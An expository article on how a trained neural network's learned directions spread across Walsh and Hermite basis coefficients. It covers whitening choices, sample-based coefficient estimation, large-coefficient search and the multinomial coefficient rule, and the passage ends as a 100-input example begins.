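# How a neural network's learned directions spread across the coefficients of a fixed basis

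## Functions, input distributions and orthonormal bases

A neural network is a function built from weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Once training has set the weights, any single number the network computes, such as its score for a class or the activation of one unit, is a function f(x) of the input x = (x₁, …, x_d). Mathematicians often study a complicated function by writing it as a sum of simpler ones, each multiplied by a number called its coefficient. Fourier analysis does this for sound waves with sines and cosines. For a network, the simpler functions are usually polynomials in the inputs.

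The coefficients depend on the choice of simple functions. A fixed basis is a set of such functions, built from the individual inputs x₁, x₂ and so on without looking at the network. But networks often work with weighted mixtures of many inputs that they learn during training. In the fixed basis, a simple function of one such mixture can have thousands of small coefficients that look like noise. The effect appears with as few as two inputs.

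### Averages over the inputs

Everything starts from a way of multiplying two functions to get a number. The inner product of f and g is

⟨f, g⟩ = E[f(x) g(x)],

where E is the average over the input distribution, the probability distribution of the inputs. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, use this definition for image data. It ties the geometry to the data: two functions that disagree only on inputs that almost never occur count as nearly the same function. It also means that a change of distribution changes which functions are orthogonal, that is, have inner product zero. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the functions f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ are orthogonal. If the two inputs have correlation 0.8, the inner product is 0.8.

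An orthonormal basis is a set of functions φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … with ⟨φᵢ, φⱼ⟩ = 0 whenever i and j differ and ⟨φᵢ, φᵢ⟩ = 1, large enough that every function with a finite mean square is a sum f = c₀φ₀ + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …. To get at one coefficient, multiply both sides by φⱼ and average. Every term on the right vanishes except the j-th, which leaves

cⱼ = E[f(x) φⱼ(x)].

So there is only one possible set of coefficients, and each of them is an average. Squaring f and averaging works the same way. The cross terms drop out and what remains is Parseval's identity:

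c₀² + c₁² + c₂² + … = E[f(x)²].

A squared coefficient is called an energy. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) uses this term when building such a basis to explain classifiers, including neural networks, that can be queried but not inspected. The energies add up to the mean square of f. For a classifier that outputs only +1 or −1, the mean square is 1, so each energy is a share of the total. If φ₀ is the constant function 1, as it is in both bases below, then c₀ is the mean of f and the remaining energies sum to its variance.

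### Walsh functions and Hermite polynomials

In the easier of the two standard cases, the inputs are independent random bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. A Walsh function is the product of a subset of the bits, such as x₂ or x₁x₃, with the empty subset giving the constant 1. There are 2ⁿ Walsh functions on n bits. Multiplying two of them cancels every bit they share, because its square is 1, and leaves the product of the bits that occur in only one. This product averages to zero if the subsets differ and equals 1 if they are the same, so the Walsh functions are orthonormal.

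O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, works through the majority vote of three bits:

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The coefficient formula gives the same first term. The bit x₁ differs from the majority only when the other two bits both differ from it, which has probability 1/4, so the average of Maj times x₁ is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The four coefficients each have size 1/2, so their energies are each 1/4 and sum to 1, as they must.

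For inputs that take any real value, the usual reference case is the standard Gaussian: independent inputs, each following the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Plain powers of x do not work as a basis here, since 1 and x² have inner product E[x²] = 1 and are therefore not orthogonal. Subtracting the overlap and rescaling gives the normalised Hermite polynomials, which begin

h₀(x) = 1,  h₁(x) = x,  h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2.

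The Gaussian averages E[x²] = 1 and E[x⁴] = 3 are enough to check h₂(x) = (x² − 1)/√2. Its inner product with h₀ is (1 − 1)/√2 = 0, its inner product with h₁ is 0 by symmetry because it involves only odd powers, and its mean square is (3 − 2 + 1)/2 = 1. Each further polynomial follows from the previous two by a short recursion. Follain and Bach (2023) give this recursion and h₃(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6 in *Nonparametric Linear Feature Learning in Regression Through Regularisation*.

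With several inputs, the basis functions are products with one Hermite polynomial per coordinate. For two inputs, taking h₁ in the first and h₂ in the second gives

h₁(x₁) h₂(x₂) = x₁(x₂² − 1)/√2.

There are infinitely many such products. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that the expansion of any function with finite mean square converges in mean square. The average squared error of a partial sum goes to zero as terms are added, though the error at particular points may stay large even after many terms. Allowing for such errors matters for networks because their nonlinear steps often have kinks or jumps that no finite polynomial can match. Real inputs are seldom fair coins or independent Gaussians, but similar constructions exist for many other distributions.

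The degree of a basis function is the sum of the orders of its one-variable factors, so h₁(x₁)h₂(x₂) has degree 3. The degree of a Walsh function is the number of bits in it. The majority vote has 3/4 of its energy at degree 1 and 1/4 at degree 3, because three of its four equal coefficient energies belong to single bits. O'Donnell's 2012 lecture notes, also titled *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, mistakenly give one half for each. Degree equals the number of inputs involved for Walsh functions, but not in general. For example, h₂(x₁) has degree 2 and involves one input.

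### Why expand a network at all

A network's weights describe it completely, but many different sets of weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weight matrices but not the function. The function's coefficients are uniquely determined once the input distribution and the basis are chosen. If only some of the coefficients are kept, the mean squared error is exactly the sum of the squares of the discarded coefficients.

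A bigger advantage is that each coefficient belongs to a specific set of inputs. The x₂x₇ term, for example, involves only inputs 2 and 7 jointly. Follain and Bach prove that, in the Hermite basis, a function does not depend on a given input if and only if every coefficient involving that input is zero. *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations* (Morales, 2025) uses the same link between coefficients and inputs to rewrite SHAP values, a popular way of dividing a model's output among its inputs. At a given point x, each term of the expansion contributes its coefficient times the value of its basis function at x, and SHAP splits that contribution equally among the inputs in the term. The original definition sums over every subset of the other inputs, and the number of subsets doubles with each input added. The rewritten sum is short when only a few coefficients matter.

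*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. In one example, a model rates how positive a film review is, and the review includes the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". SPEX hides many combinations of words, records the model's rating of each version, and expands the rating in Walsh functions, with one bit per word for hidden or visible. Methods that score words one at a time give both "never" and "fails" positive scores. The Walsh expansion has a term for the pair, so it can show that the praise comes from the double negative. SPEX handles around 1,000 inputs and reconstructs the models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than the one-at-a-time methods.

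Orthonormality matters in practice. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which used a non-orthogonal basis, failed because it amplified noise. But their result also depends on a small number of coefficients accounting for most of the output in their setting. That is plausible for words in a sentence, where a word or a pair of words is a natural unit. Their input distribution is also special, since it consists of random maskings of a single text. By contrast, a neuron that sums a thousand pixels, each with a different weight, depends on all of them, so listing its inputs explains very little.

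### Functions of a few projections

A single neuron computes σ(w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d is a weighted sum of the inputs, b is a constant and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as max(0, t). The number w·x is the projection of x onto the direction of w, multiplied by the length of w. Moving x at right angles to w leaves the neuron's output unchanged, even if many inputs change.

Statisticians call a function of the form f(x) = g(w·x) a single-index function, where the link function g takes one variable. A convenient convention is to give w length 1 and include the scale in g. For example, a neuron with activation σ, bias b and weight vector 3w has the link function g(t) = σ(3t + b). If the inputs are standard Gaussian, w·x is also standard Gaussian because w has length 1, so g can be expanded in the Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on.

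A multi-index function depends on a few projections instead of one. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, write it as f(x) = g(Lx), where L is a matrix with r rows, one per direction, and g is a link function of r variables. They take r to be as small as possible. The span of the rows is the index subspace. The function still determines only this subspace, not the individual rows, because one can rotate the rows within the subspace and undo the rotation inside g. For r = 1, the function determines w up to sign.

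A network whose first layer computes m weighted sums of the input is a multi-index function with r at most m, whatever the later layers do. The definition therefore covers almost every function, and it is informative only when r is much smaller than the number of inputs d.

The majority vote from earlier is also a neuron. It is the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃, so it depends only on the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3, yet it has four non-zero Walsh coefficients. With Gaussian inputs, we can rotate the basis to match the learned directions. Rotation leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, so Hermite polynomials in any rotated coordinates also form an orthonormal basis, a fact that Follain and Bach use. If we rotate the axes until the first r of them span the index subspace, we get the learned coordinates, in which only basis functions that depend solely on the first r coordinates can have non-zero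 coefficients. We can't do the same with random bits, because a projection of bits is generally not a bit. For example, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 takes the values −√2, 0 and √2, so it can't serve as a coordinate for Walsh functions.

### The problem in two dimensions

Take two standard Gaussian inputs and a unit that responds to their sum. Let

u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,  f(x) = h₂(u) = (u² − 1)/√2.

If we take u as the first axis and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 as the second, f is a basis function, so one coefficient is 1 and the others are zero.

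To see f in the original axes, multiply out the square: u² = ½x₁² + ½x₂² + x₁x₂. Splitting the −1 evenly between the two squares and dividing by √2 gives

f(x) = ½ · (x₁² − 1)/√2 + ½ · (x₂² − 1)/√2 + (1/√2) · x₁x₂.

All three functions on the right belong to the Hermite basis in x₁ and x₂. Their coefficients are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/√2, so their energies are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which sum to 1. The function still has only one feature, but the fixed basis splits that feature's energy across three coefficients.

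The same calculation for the other diagonal, h₂(v), changes one sign.

| Basis function | Coefficient in h₂(u) | Coefficient in h₂(v) | Energy in either |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁² − 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (x₂² − 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x₁x₂ | 1/√2 | −1/√2 | 1/2 |

The directions u and v are at right angles, and h₂(u) and h₂(v) are orthogonal functions, but their energies are identical. A plot of the energies alone does not show the difference between a unit that responds to the sum of the inputs and one that responds to their difference, because only the signs of the coefficients distinguish them.

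How far the energy spreads depends on the angle between the learned direction and the input axes. For a direction at angle θ to the x₁ axis, the coefficients, in the order of the table, are cos²θ, sin²θ and √2 cosθ sinθ. Their squares sum to (cos²θ + sin²θ)², which is 1 at every angle. At θ = 0, only the first coefficient is nonzero. At 10 degrees, the first still holds 94% of the energy and the product term about 6%, so the spectrum is still close to a single coefficient. At 45 degrees, no basis function holds more than half. A function that is entirely of degree 2 in one set of axes is entirely of degree 2 in every other.

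The basis has only three functions of degree 2 when there are two inputs, which limits how widely a direction can spread, but it has 5,050 when there are a hundred. By the multinomial formula in *Topics in Gaussian Wiener chaos expansion* (2026), if a direction has some weight on every input, h₂ of the projection onto it has a non-zero coefficient on every degree-2 basis function.

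## Choosing a basis and estimating a network's coefficients

To compute a trained network's spectrum, one picks the axes, then the one-variable functions and the highest degree, and then averages over samples. Real inputs are correlated, not quite Gaussian, and often number in the hundreds, so each step involves a choice that changes the coefficients.

### Whitening and the choice of axes

The Hermite basis is meant for standard Gaussian inputs, which are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. The usual first step is therefore whitening: subtract the mean and apply a linear map z = Wx that makes every variance 1 and every correlation zero. If Σ is the covariance matrix of x, W has to satisfy WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. This condition has infinitely many solutions, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*. They all have the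 form

W = QΣ^(−1/2),

where Q is any rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Uncorrelated variables with variance 1 stay that way when rotated, so the covariance can't single out one set of axes. Somebody has to choose them.

PCA whitening takes the principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ranked by variance, and rescales each to variance 1. ZCA whitening sets Q to the identity, and Kessy and colleagues prove that this keeps z as close as possible to x in total squared distance. Cholesky whitening goes through the inputs in order. It only rescales the first, and it removes from each later input whatever the earlier ones predict.

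PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening give different coordinates for two Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. PCA gives z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√3.6 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√0.4. ZCA gives z₁ = 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂ and z₂ = 1.49x₂ − 0.75x₁. Cholesky gives z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6. For a unit that computes h₂ of the rescaled sum (x₁ + x₂)/√3.6, the energies are as follows.

| Whitening | h₂(z₁) | h₂(z₂) | z₁z₂ |
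|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ZCA | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cholesky | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

PCA looks best here only because the unit responds to a principal component. For a unit that computes h₂(x₁), Cholesky whitening gives a single coefficient, while PCA gives three, whose squares are 0.81, 0.01 and 0.18. No choice of whitening gives a single coefficient for both h₂(x₁) and h₂(x₂), because x₁ and x₂ are correlated and the whitened coordinates are not.

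Kessy and colleagues recommend a version of ZCA for staying close to the original variables and a version of PCA for compressing them. Both versions first rescale each input to variance 1, so the units don't matter. For expanding a network, ZCA makes sense if the aim is to describe the network in terms of pixels or other inputs. PCA makes it easier to drop axes, and Karkada and colleagues use it for their image data. Either method requires dropping axes with zero variance, such as a pixel that is black in every image, because no rescaling can bring their variance to 1. Dropping axes with small but non-zero variance is riskier, because a network can depend on a direction in which the data hardly vary.

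Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested how much the choice of whitening method matters for explanations. They trained classifiers on 8×8 images with a T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a correlated background, and ran 16 methods that score the importance of each pixel. ZCA and two close relatives brought average explanation performance nearly to the level reached on uncorrelated backgrounds. Cholesky whitening did worse. It also depends on the order of the pixels, which is arbitrary for an image, because it leaves the top-left pixel as it is and removes from each later pixel what the earlier ones predict. The gains varied a lot between scoring methods. Clark and colleagues trained a new model on each whitened version of the data, so their results don't isolate the effect of changing the axes for one fixed network.

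### Polynomials and the highest degree

Each coordinate needs its own one-variable functions. Hermite polynomials suit coordinates that are roughly Gaussian. For a feature with finitely many values, Morales, as well as Koriche and Bounia, build orthonormal functions from the probabilities of those values, starting with the constant 1. For example, a bit that equals +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so its second function is (x − 0.8)/0.6, with values 1/3 and −3. If the features are independent, products of these functions over the features give the full basis. A feature with three or more values has several such bases. The choice affects the individual coefficients, but Koriche and Bounia note that it does not change the total energy on any set of features.

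The number of products limits the degree. A product of total degree at most k in d inputs amounts to distributing k units of degree among the d inputs and one extra slot for units left over, so there are

C(d + k, k) = (d + k)! / (d! k!)

of them, the count that *Compressive Sampling of Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2014) gives.

| Inputs d | Degree ≤ 1 | Degree ≤ 2 | Degree ≤ 3 | Degree ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
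| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | 80,931,145 | 15.9 billion |

The last row is for a 28×28 image, which is small by current standards. Karkada and colleagues used 30,000 polynomials, the most that would fit in their GPU's memory alongside 80,000 samples. That is enough to include all polynomials up to degree 2 in 243 principal components, or up to degree 3 in 54.

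Engineers who expand computationally intensive simulations in polynomials often reduce the number of terms by leaving out products of several inputs. According to *Enhancing ℓ₁-minimization estimates of polynomial chaos expansions using basis selection* (2014), this is a poor choice for functions with large coefficients on those products. Units that respond to sums of inputs are functions of this kind. In the two-input example at 45 degrees, the product x₁x₂ alone held half the energy. It is safer to keep every term up to a chosen degree and then use Parseval's identity to check how much energy is missing.

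### Averaging over samples

A coefficient c is an average over the inputs, so the obvious estimate is to run the network on N of them and average the products:

ĉ = (1/N) Σₙ f(xₙ) φ(xₙ).

The N outputs need computing only once, since the same ones serve for every coefficient. A single product f(x)φ(x) has variance E[f²φ²] − c², and averaging N independent products divides this by N. The standard error is therefore

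SE(ĉ) = √((E[f²φ²] − c²)/N).

For Walsh functions, φ² is always 1, so E[f²φ²] is the mean square of f, and the standard error is at most the root mean square of f divided by √N. For an output with root mean square 1 and 50,000 samples, this bound is 0.0045. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

For Hermite polynomials, φ² is 1 only on average. The same rule is a good approximation if φ² and f² are nearly uncorrelated, for example when f depends a little on each of a hundred inputs and φ involves just two of them. It fails when f is close to a basis function. If f = φ = h₂(x₁), then E[f²φ²] = E[h₂(x₁)⁴] = 15, and the standard error is √14/√N, or about 3.7/√N. So the rule works best for the small coefficients of a spread-out function, and can underestimate the error in large ones by a factor of several.

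This can't happen if the output is bounded. If |f| ≤ 1, then E[f²φ²] ≤ E[φ²] = 1, and the standard error is at most 1/√N for every orthonormal basis function, whatever its degree. Koriche and Bounia rely on this bound for classifiers that output ±1. Because rare feature values can still make single products very large, Koriche and Bounia also split the samples into blocks, average each block and take the median of the averages. A few extreme samples can then distort only a few of the block averages.

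The number of samples needed grows slowly with the number of coefficients being estimated. For bounded functions of random bits, *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) uses the standard result that on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² samples are enough to estimate one coefficient to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing δ with δ/M is enough to estimate M coefficients from the same samples, all to within ε, with the same overall probability. At δ = 0.05, going from one coefficient to a million multiplies the standard bound on the sample size by about five.

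The main alternative is to fit the coefficients by regression. *Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (Lüthen, Marelli and Sudret, 2020) surveys such methods for simulations that need so much computation that only a few runs are practical. The methods assume that few terms matter, and the choice of fitting algorithm and sampling scheme can change the mean squared error by several orders of magnitude. With Hermite polynomials and Gaussian samples, the number of samples needed may also grow exponentially with the degree, according to *Coherence Motivated Sampling and Convergence Analysis of Least-Squares Polynomial Chaos Regression* (2014). These methods are less necessary for a trained network, which usually takes little compute to run, and their main assumption fits poorly because a learned direction tends to produce many small terms.

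### Correcting for data that are not Gaussian

Whitening fixes only means, variances and correlations. Orthogonality of the Hermite polynomials also depends on higher moments such as E[z₁²z₂²], which is 1 for independent inputs but can differ from 1 for inputs that are only uncorrelated.

Images that differ in contrast are a simple example. Let z = s·g, where g is a standard Gaussian vector of 100 coordinates and the squared contrast s² is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability. The coordinates of z have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so whitening doesn't change them. But E[z₁²z₂²] = E[s⁴] = 1.25, and after each h₂(zᵢ) is rescaled to mean square 1, every pair has inner product 1/11. A function that equals the rescaled h₂(z₁) therefore seems to have a coefficient of 1/11 on each of the other 99. These coefficients add 99/121 ≈ 0.82 to the measured energy, for a total of 1.82, while the true mean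 square is 1. More samples don't remove this error, because it is present even in the exact expectations.

Karkada and colleagues found that on real images, the plain averages overstated the energy of overlapping polynomials. They could check the coefficients only indirectly, by using them to predict the learning curves of kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. They first tried ordinary linear regression on all 30,000 polynomials. It did badly, partly because the parts of the target outside those polynomials acted as noise, and partly because regression uses rough, high-degree polynomials as readily as smooth ones. They then fitted the polynomials one at a time, subtracting each fitted term from the target before the next fit. This worked on Gaussian data, but on real images it still assigned too much energy to the overlapping polynomials.

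What worked was to correct the polynomials themselves, by the Gram–Schmidt process. Write hᵢ for the list of values that the i-th polynomial takes on the samples. Going through the list in order, replace each hᵢ by

hᵢ − Σ_{j<i} ⟨h̃ⱼ, hᵢ⟩ h̃ⱼ,

rescaled to length 1, where h̃ⱼ are the polynomials already corrected. The corrected set is exactly orthonormal on the samples, and the coefficients are its inner products with the network's outputs. With these coefficients, the predicted learning curves matched the measured ones on several image datasets and targets.

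The order matters because any overlap between two polynomials is assigned to the one that comes first. Karkada and colleagues sort them by increasing degree, so a polynomial of degree 2 has no energy above degree 2, whatever the data. On data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, for example, x and h₃(x) overlap. A linear function gets only a linear coefficient if x comes first, but part of it would count as cubic if h₃(x) did. Within one degree the order is a convention, so in the contrast example the energies of h₂(z₁) and h₂(z₂) depend slightly on which comes first.

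The corrected version of h₂(z₂) contains a little of h₂(z₁), so a coefficient no longer belongs strictly to one set of inputs. The number of samples also limits how many terms a fit can estimate reliably. Fitting 30,000 orthonormal terms to 80,000 samples of pure noise captures 30,000/80,000, or 37.5%, of the noise's energy on average, even though every true coefficient is zero.

### Walsh analysis of trained networks

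Inputs of ±1 need no whitening if one is free to choose them, since one can feed the network random bits. *A Walsh Analysis of Multilayer Perceptron Function* (Swingler, 2014) did this with multilayer perceptrons, which are networks of fully connected layers. The method is to train the network, generate all possible inputs or a random sample, record the outputs, and average their products with Walsh functions.

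Swingler first tested tasks whose spectrum he knew in advance. Counting the +1s in the input needs only single-bit terms. A network trained on this task first acquired too many non-zero coefficients and didn't lose the extra ones until almost 1,000 passes through the data after its error had settled, so a settled error did not mean the function had stopped changing. A second task, measuring the left-right symmetry of a small image, needs only pairs of bits. The error fell sharply when the pair coefficients overtook the single-bit ones. Another network with the same layout got stuck with mostly single-bit terms and never solved the task.

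Swingler then trained a network to recognise the ten digits drawn on a 25-pixel grid and estimated the network's coefficients from 50,000 random inputs. The network relied on a few distinctive pixels when trained on clean digits, but its single-pixel coefficients covered more of each digit's shape when the training images had 30% noise.

Swingler's *Opening the Black Box* (2016) extended this to MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a network with 20 hidden units. Flipping 10% of the pixels during training raised the network's accuracy from 89% to 93%. Swingler also rebuilt the outputs from the single-pixel terms alone to see how much of the function they captured. The root mean squared error was 0.17 for the plain network, 0.32 for the one trained with noise, and 0.10 for one trained on randomly shifted digits. The low error for shifted digits was a surprise,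 because shifting should make single pixels less informative.

A lower error does not by itself mean that the single-pixel terms account for more of the network, though Swingler reads it that way. The share of energy missed is the squared error divided by the variance of the output, so an error of 0.10 could be large for an output that barely varies. Estimating 784 coefficients from 50,000 inputs also adds a sampling error of about √(784/50,000) ≈ 0.125 times the root mean square of the output. Each input is 784 random bits and looks like television static rather than a digit, so the coefficients describe how the network responds to static, which may differ from how it responds to handwriting.

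The standard error derived above does not depend on a coefficient's order, since a product of ten bits is ±1 just like a single bit. Both papers nevertheless state that the number of samples needed for an accurate coefficient grows exponentially with its order. The number of coefficients to look at does grow with order, and MNIST images already have 306,936 pairs of pixels. Swingler suggests looking first at neighbouring pixels, which leaves 2,970 pairs, but this would miss most of the terms from a unit that adds up pixels from all over the image.

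### Searching for large coefficients

If only a few coefficients are large, it is possible to find them without computing the rest. The classic method for random bits is the Goldreich–Levin algorithm. It sorts the Walsh functions into branches according to which of the first p bits they contain, and estimates the total energy of a branch without knowing any coefficient in it. Split the input into its first p bits u and the remaining bits v, and let φ be the product of the chosen bits in u. The energy of the branch is

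E[f(u, v) φ(u) · f(u′, v) φ(u′)],

where u and u′ are independent but v is shared. Averaging f(u, v)φ(u) over u leaves a function of v whose coefficients are exactly those in the branch, and the second draw u′ turns this into an average square. If the energy is below θ², no coefficient in the branch can reach θ in size, so the algorithm drops the whole branch. Otherwise it splits the branch on the next bit. For a function with mean square 1, at most 1/θ² branches at each level can hold energy θ² or more, which keeps the search short even though there are 2ⁿ Walsh functions. *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021) states the guarantee: with high probability the list includes every coefficient of size at least θ and none smaller than θ/2, and its length is of order 1/θ².

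Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, adapt this search to the inside of a network. They reduce each neuron in a layer to +1 or −1 and treat the network's final score as a function of these bits. Most random bit patterns would be useless here because they never occur when the network runs on real data. They set the function to zero on those patterns, so only the patterns that do occur contribute to the coefficients.

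A further difficulty is that different Walsh functions can be equal on every pattern that occurs. Reing and colleagues give an example with five neurons and four such patterns. In all four, x₃ = x₄ = x₁x₂, x₅ = 1, and the output equals x₃. The product of all five neurons also equals x₃ on these patterns, so it gets the same coefficient as x₃ alone. In total, 8 of the 32 Walsh functions share the energy equally, even though x₃ alone determines the output. Reing and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds a neuron to a set only if it is nearly uncorrelated with the products of the neurons already there.

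The method recovered each bit's importance more accurately than the standard attribution methods did when tested on a known function of four bits hidden among 96 bits of noise. The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Reing and colleagues studied one layer of a version of RoBERTa trained to label emotions in text, and found sets of up to four neurons with large joint coefficients. Changing at least one of these sets altered the label for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. But changing the neurons one at a time gave a different result from changing them together in only 0.96% of cases, so interactions seldom decided the label.

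Koriche and Bounia use the search to find a small set K of features that nearly determines a classifier's output. They measure relevance as the probability that two random inputs with the same values on K get the same label. For a classifier with outputs ±1 and independent features, this is exactly

relevance(K) = (1 + energy of all coefficients that involve only features in K)/2.

For the majority vote of three bits, one bit has energy 1/4 and so relevance 5/8, and two bits have relevance 3/4. The algorithm finds the large coefficients, discards features with little energy, and tries every set of up to k of the remaining features. The relevance of the set it selects is within ε of the best possible, with a probability that the user sets along with ε.

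In tests on small networks trained on nine tabular datasets with 8 to 20 features, the spectral search found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method that adds one feature at a time. But the greedy method always came close on these datasets, and it finished in under a second, while the spectral search with k = 5 took 4 to 41 minutes. On an artificial task where several features help only in combination, the spectral search succeeded in all 40 runs, while the greedy method usually stopped after one feature.

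With about 60 features, runs took several hours and the method failed because the energy was spread over so many features that none passed the threshold. The guarantee held only because ε was larger than any gain an explanation could achieve. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* likewise describes the search as a tool for functions whose energy is concentrated on a small set of coefficients.

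A function of a single projection can fail this condition completely. Take 100 random bits with sum S, and let f = (S² − 100)/(2√4950), which has mean square 1. Multiplying out S² gives every pair of bits the same coefficient, 1/√4950 ≈ 0.014, and everything else zero. Finding these coefficients would require θ to be that small, and the sample size from Koriche and Bounia's analysis, 64/θ⁴ per block, would then be about 1.6 billion. Estimating all 4,950 pair coefficients directly from sample averages, with a standard error of about a fifth of each coefficient, takes around 125,000 samples.

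## What one learned direction looks like in a fixed basis

The squared sum of 100 random bits gave 4,950 equal coefficients. When x is standard Gaussian and w has length 1, an exact rule gives all the coefficients of g(w·x) for every link function g and every direction w.

### The coefficient rule

A multi-index β = (β₁, …, β_d) lists the order of the Hermite polynomial in each coordinate. Its basis function is H_β(x) = h_{β₁}(x₁) ⋯ h_{β_d}(x_d), its degree is m = β₁ + … + β_d, and its factorial is β! = β₁! ⋯ β_d!. With two inputs, for example, β = (1, 2) gives H_β(x) = h₁(x₁)h₂(x₂) and β! = 2.

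The first step is to expand the link function in one variable,

g(t) = g₀h₀(t) + g₁h₁(t) + g₂h₂(t) + …,  with g_m = E[g(t)h_m(t)],

where t is a standard Gaussian number. What remains is to write h_m(w·x) in terms of the separate coordinates. The quickest way is through a generating function, a single expression that contains all the Hermite polynomials at once:

exp(st − s²/2) = Σ_m s^m h_m(t)/√(m!).

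*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* gives the version for many variables. Now put t = w·x. The squares of the weights sum to 1, so s² = s²w₁² + … + s²w_d², and the exponential splits into one factor per input:

exp(s w·x − s²/2) = ∏ᵢ exp(s wᵢxᵢ − s²wᵢ²/2).

Each factor is again the generating function, with swᵢ in place of s and xᵢ in place of t. Expanding every factor and collecting the terms in s^m gives

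h_m(w·x) = Σ_{|β|=m} √(m!/β!) · w₁^{β₁} ⋯ w_d^{β_d} · H_β(x),

where the sum runs over all multi-indices of degree m. The coefficient of g(w·x) on H_β is therefore

c_β = g_m · √(m!/β!) · w₁^{β₁} ⋯ w_d^{β_d}.

The identity is classical. The MaRDI portal's *DLMF:18.18.E11* gives it as an addition theorem for the physicists' Hermite polynomials. These differ from the ones used here by powers of two, which cancel from both sides.

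Smooth functions allow a second derivation. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) proves, by repeated integration by parts, that the coefficient on H_β equals the average of the corresponding partial derivative, divided by √(β!). Differentiating g(w·x) once with respect to xᵢ brings out a factor wᵢ, so the average derivative is w₁^{β₁} ⋯ w_d^{β_d} times the average of the m-th derivative of g, which is √(m!) g_m. Dividing by √(β!) gives the same rule as before. This proof doesn't cover the ReLU, max(0, t), because of its kink, but the generating-function derivation does, because it doesn't need derivatives of g.

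With w = (cosθ, sinθ) and g = h₂, the rule reproduces the coefficients of the two-input example.

The factor √(m!/β!) looks less arbitrary when the coefficients of one degree are arranged in an array. At degree 2, the array is a matrix with the coefficient of h₂(xᵢ) in position (i, i) and the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ, divided by √2, in both (i, j) and (j, i). The squared entries still sum to the energy of the degree, and the matrix equals g₂wwᵀ. In general, *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* shows that each entry of the coefficient tensor of degree m, the symmetric array of all coefficients of that degree, is g_m times a product of m weights. So with a hundred inputs, 100 weights and the number g₂ determine all 5,050 coefficients of degree 2.

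### Energy shares are probabilities

Squaring the rule and dividing by g_m² gives the share of the degree-m energy that falls on each basis function:

p_β = m!/(β₁! ⋯ β_d!) · (w₁²)^{β₁} ⋯ (w_d²)^{β_d}.

The probabilities p_β form a multinomial distribution. If a die has one face per input, and face i comes up with probability wᵢ², then p_β is the probability that m rolls show face 1 exactly β₁ times, face 2 exactly β₂ times, and so on. At degree 2, two rolls of the same face correspond to h₂(xᵢ), and two different faces correspond to xᵢxⱼ. The mixed terms get a factor of 2 because the two faces can come up in either order.

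Probabilities sum to 1, so the total energy at degree m is g_m² for every direction w. The direction affects only how that total splits among the degree-m basis functions. We can therefore find the size of every g_m by summing the squared coefficients at each degree in the fixed basis, even if w is unknown.

Taking the same sum with two different directions measures how much their functions overlap, which the total energy does not show. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that h_m(w·x) and h_m(v·x) have inner product (w·v)^m for unit vectors w and v. If the directions are 60 degrees apart, the inner product is 1/2 at degree 1 and 1/16 at degree 4. The two functions have the same energy at every degree, but their overlap shrinks as the degree rises.

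The energy at each degree does not depend on the axes for any function of standard Gaussian inputs, including one with several learned directions, because a rotation only mixes Hermite polynomials of the same degree. *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition* (Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the natural basis for single-index functions is the spherical harmonics, which depend only on the input's direction x/|x|, with the length |x| treated separately. This splits h₂(w·x) into a part that depends only on |x|, and so is the same for every w, and a part that depends on w. With d inputs, the first part holds 1/d of the energy, so at d = 100 the part that can distinguish one direction from another holds 99%.

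### One hundred equal weights

Take d = 100 inputs and give them all the weight 0.1, so that w has length 1. Let

f(x) = h₂(w·x) = ((w·x)² − 1)/√2.

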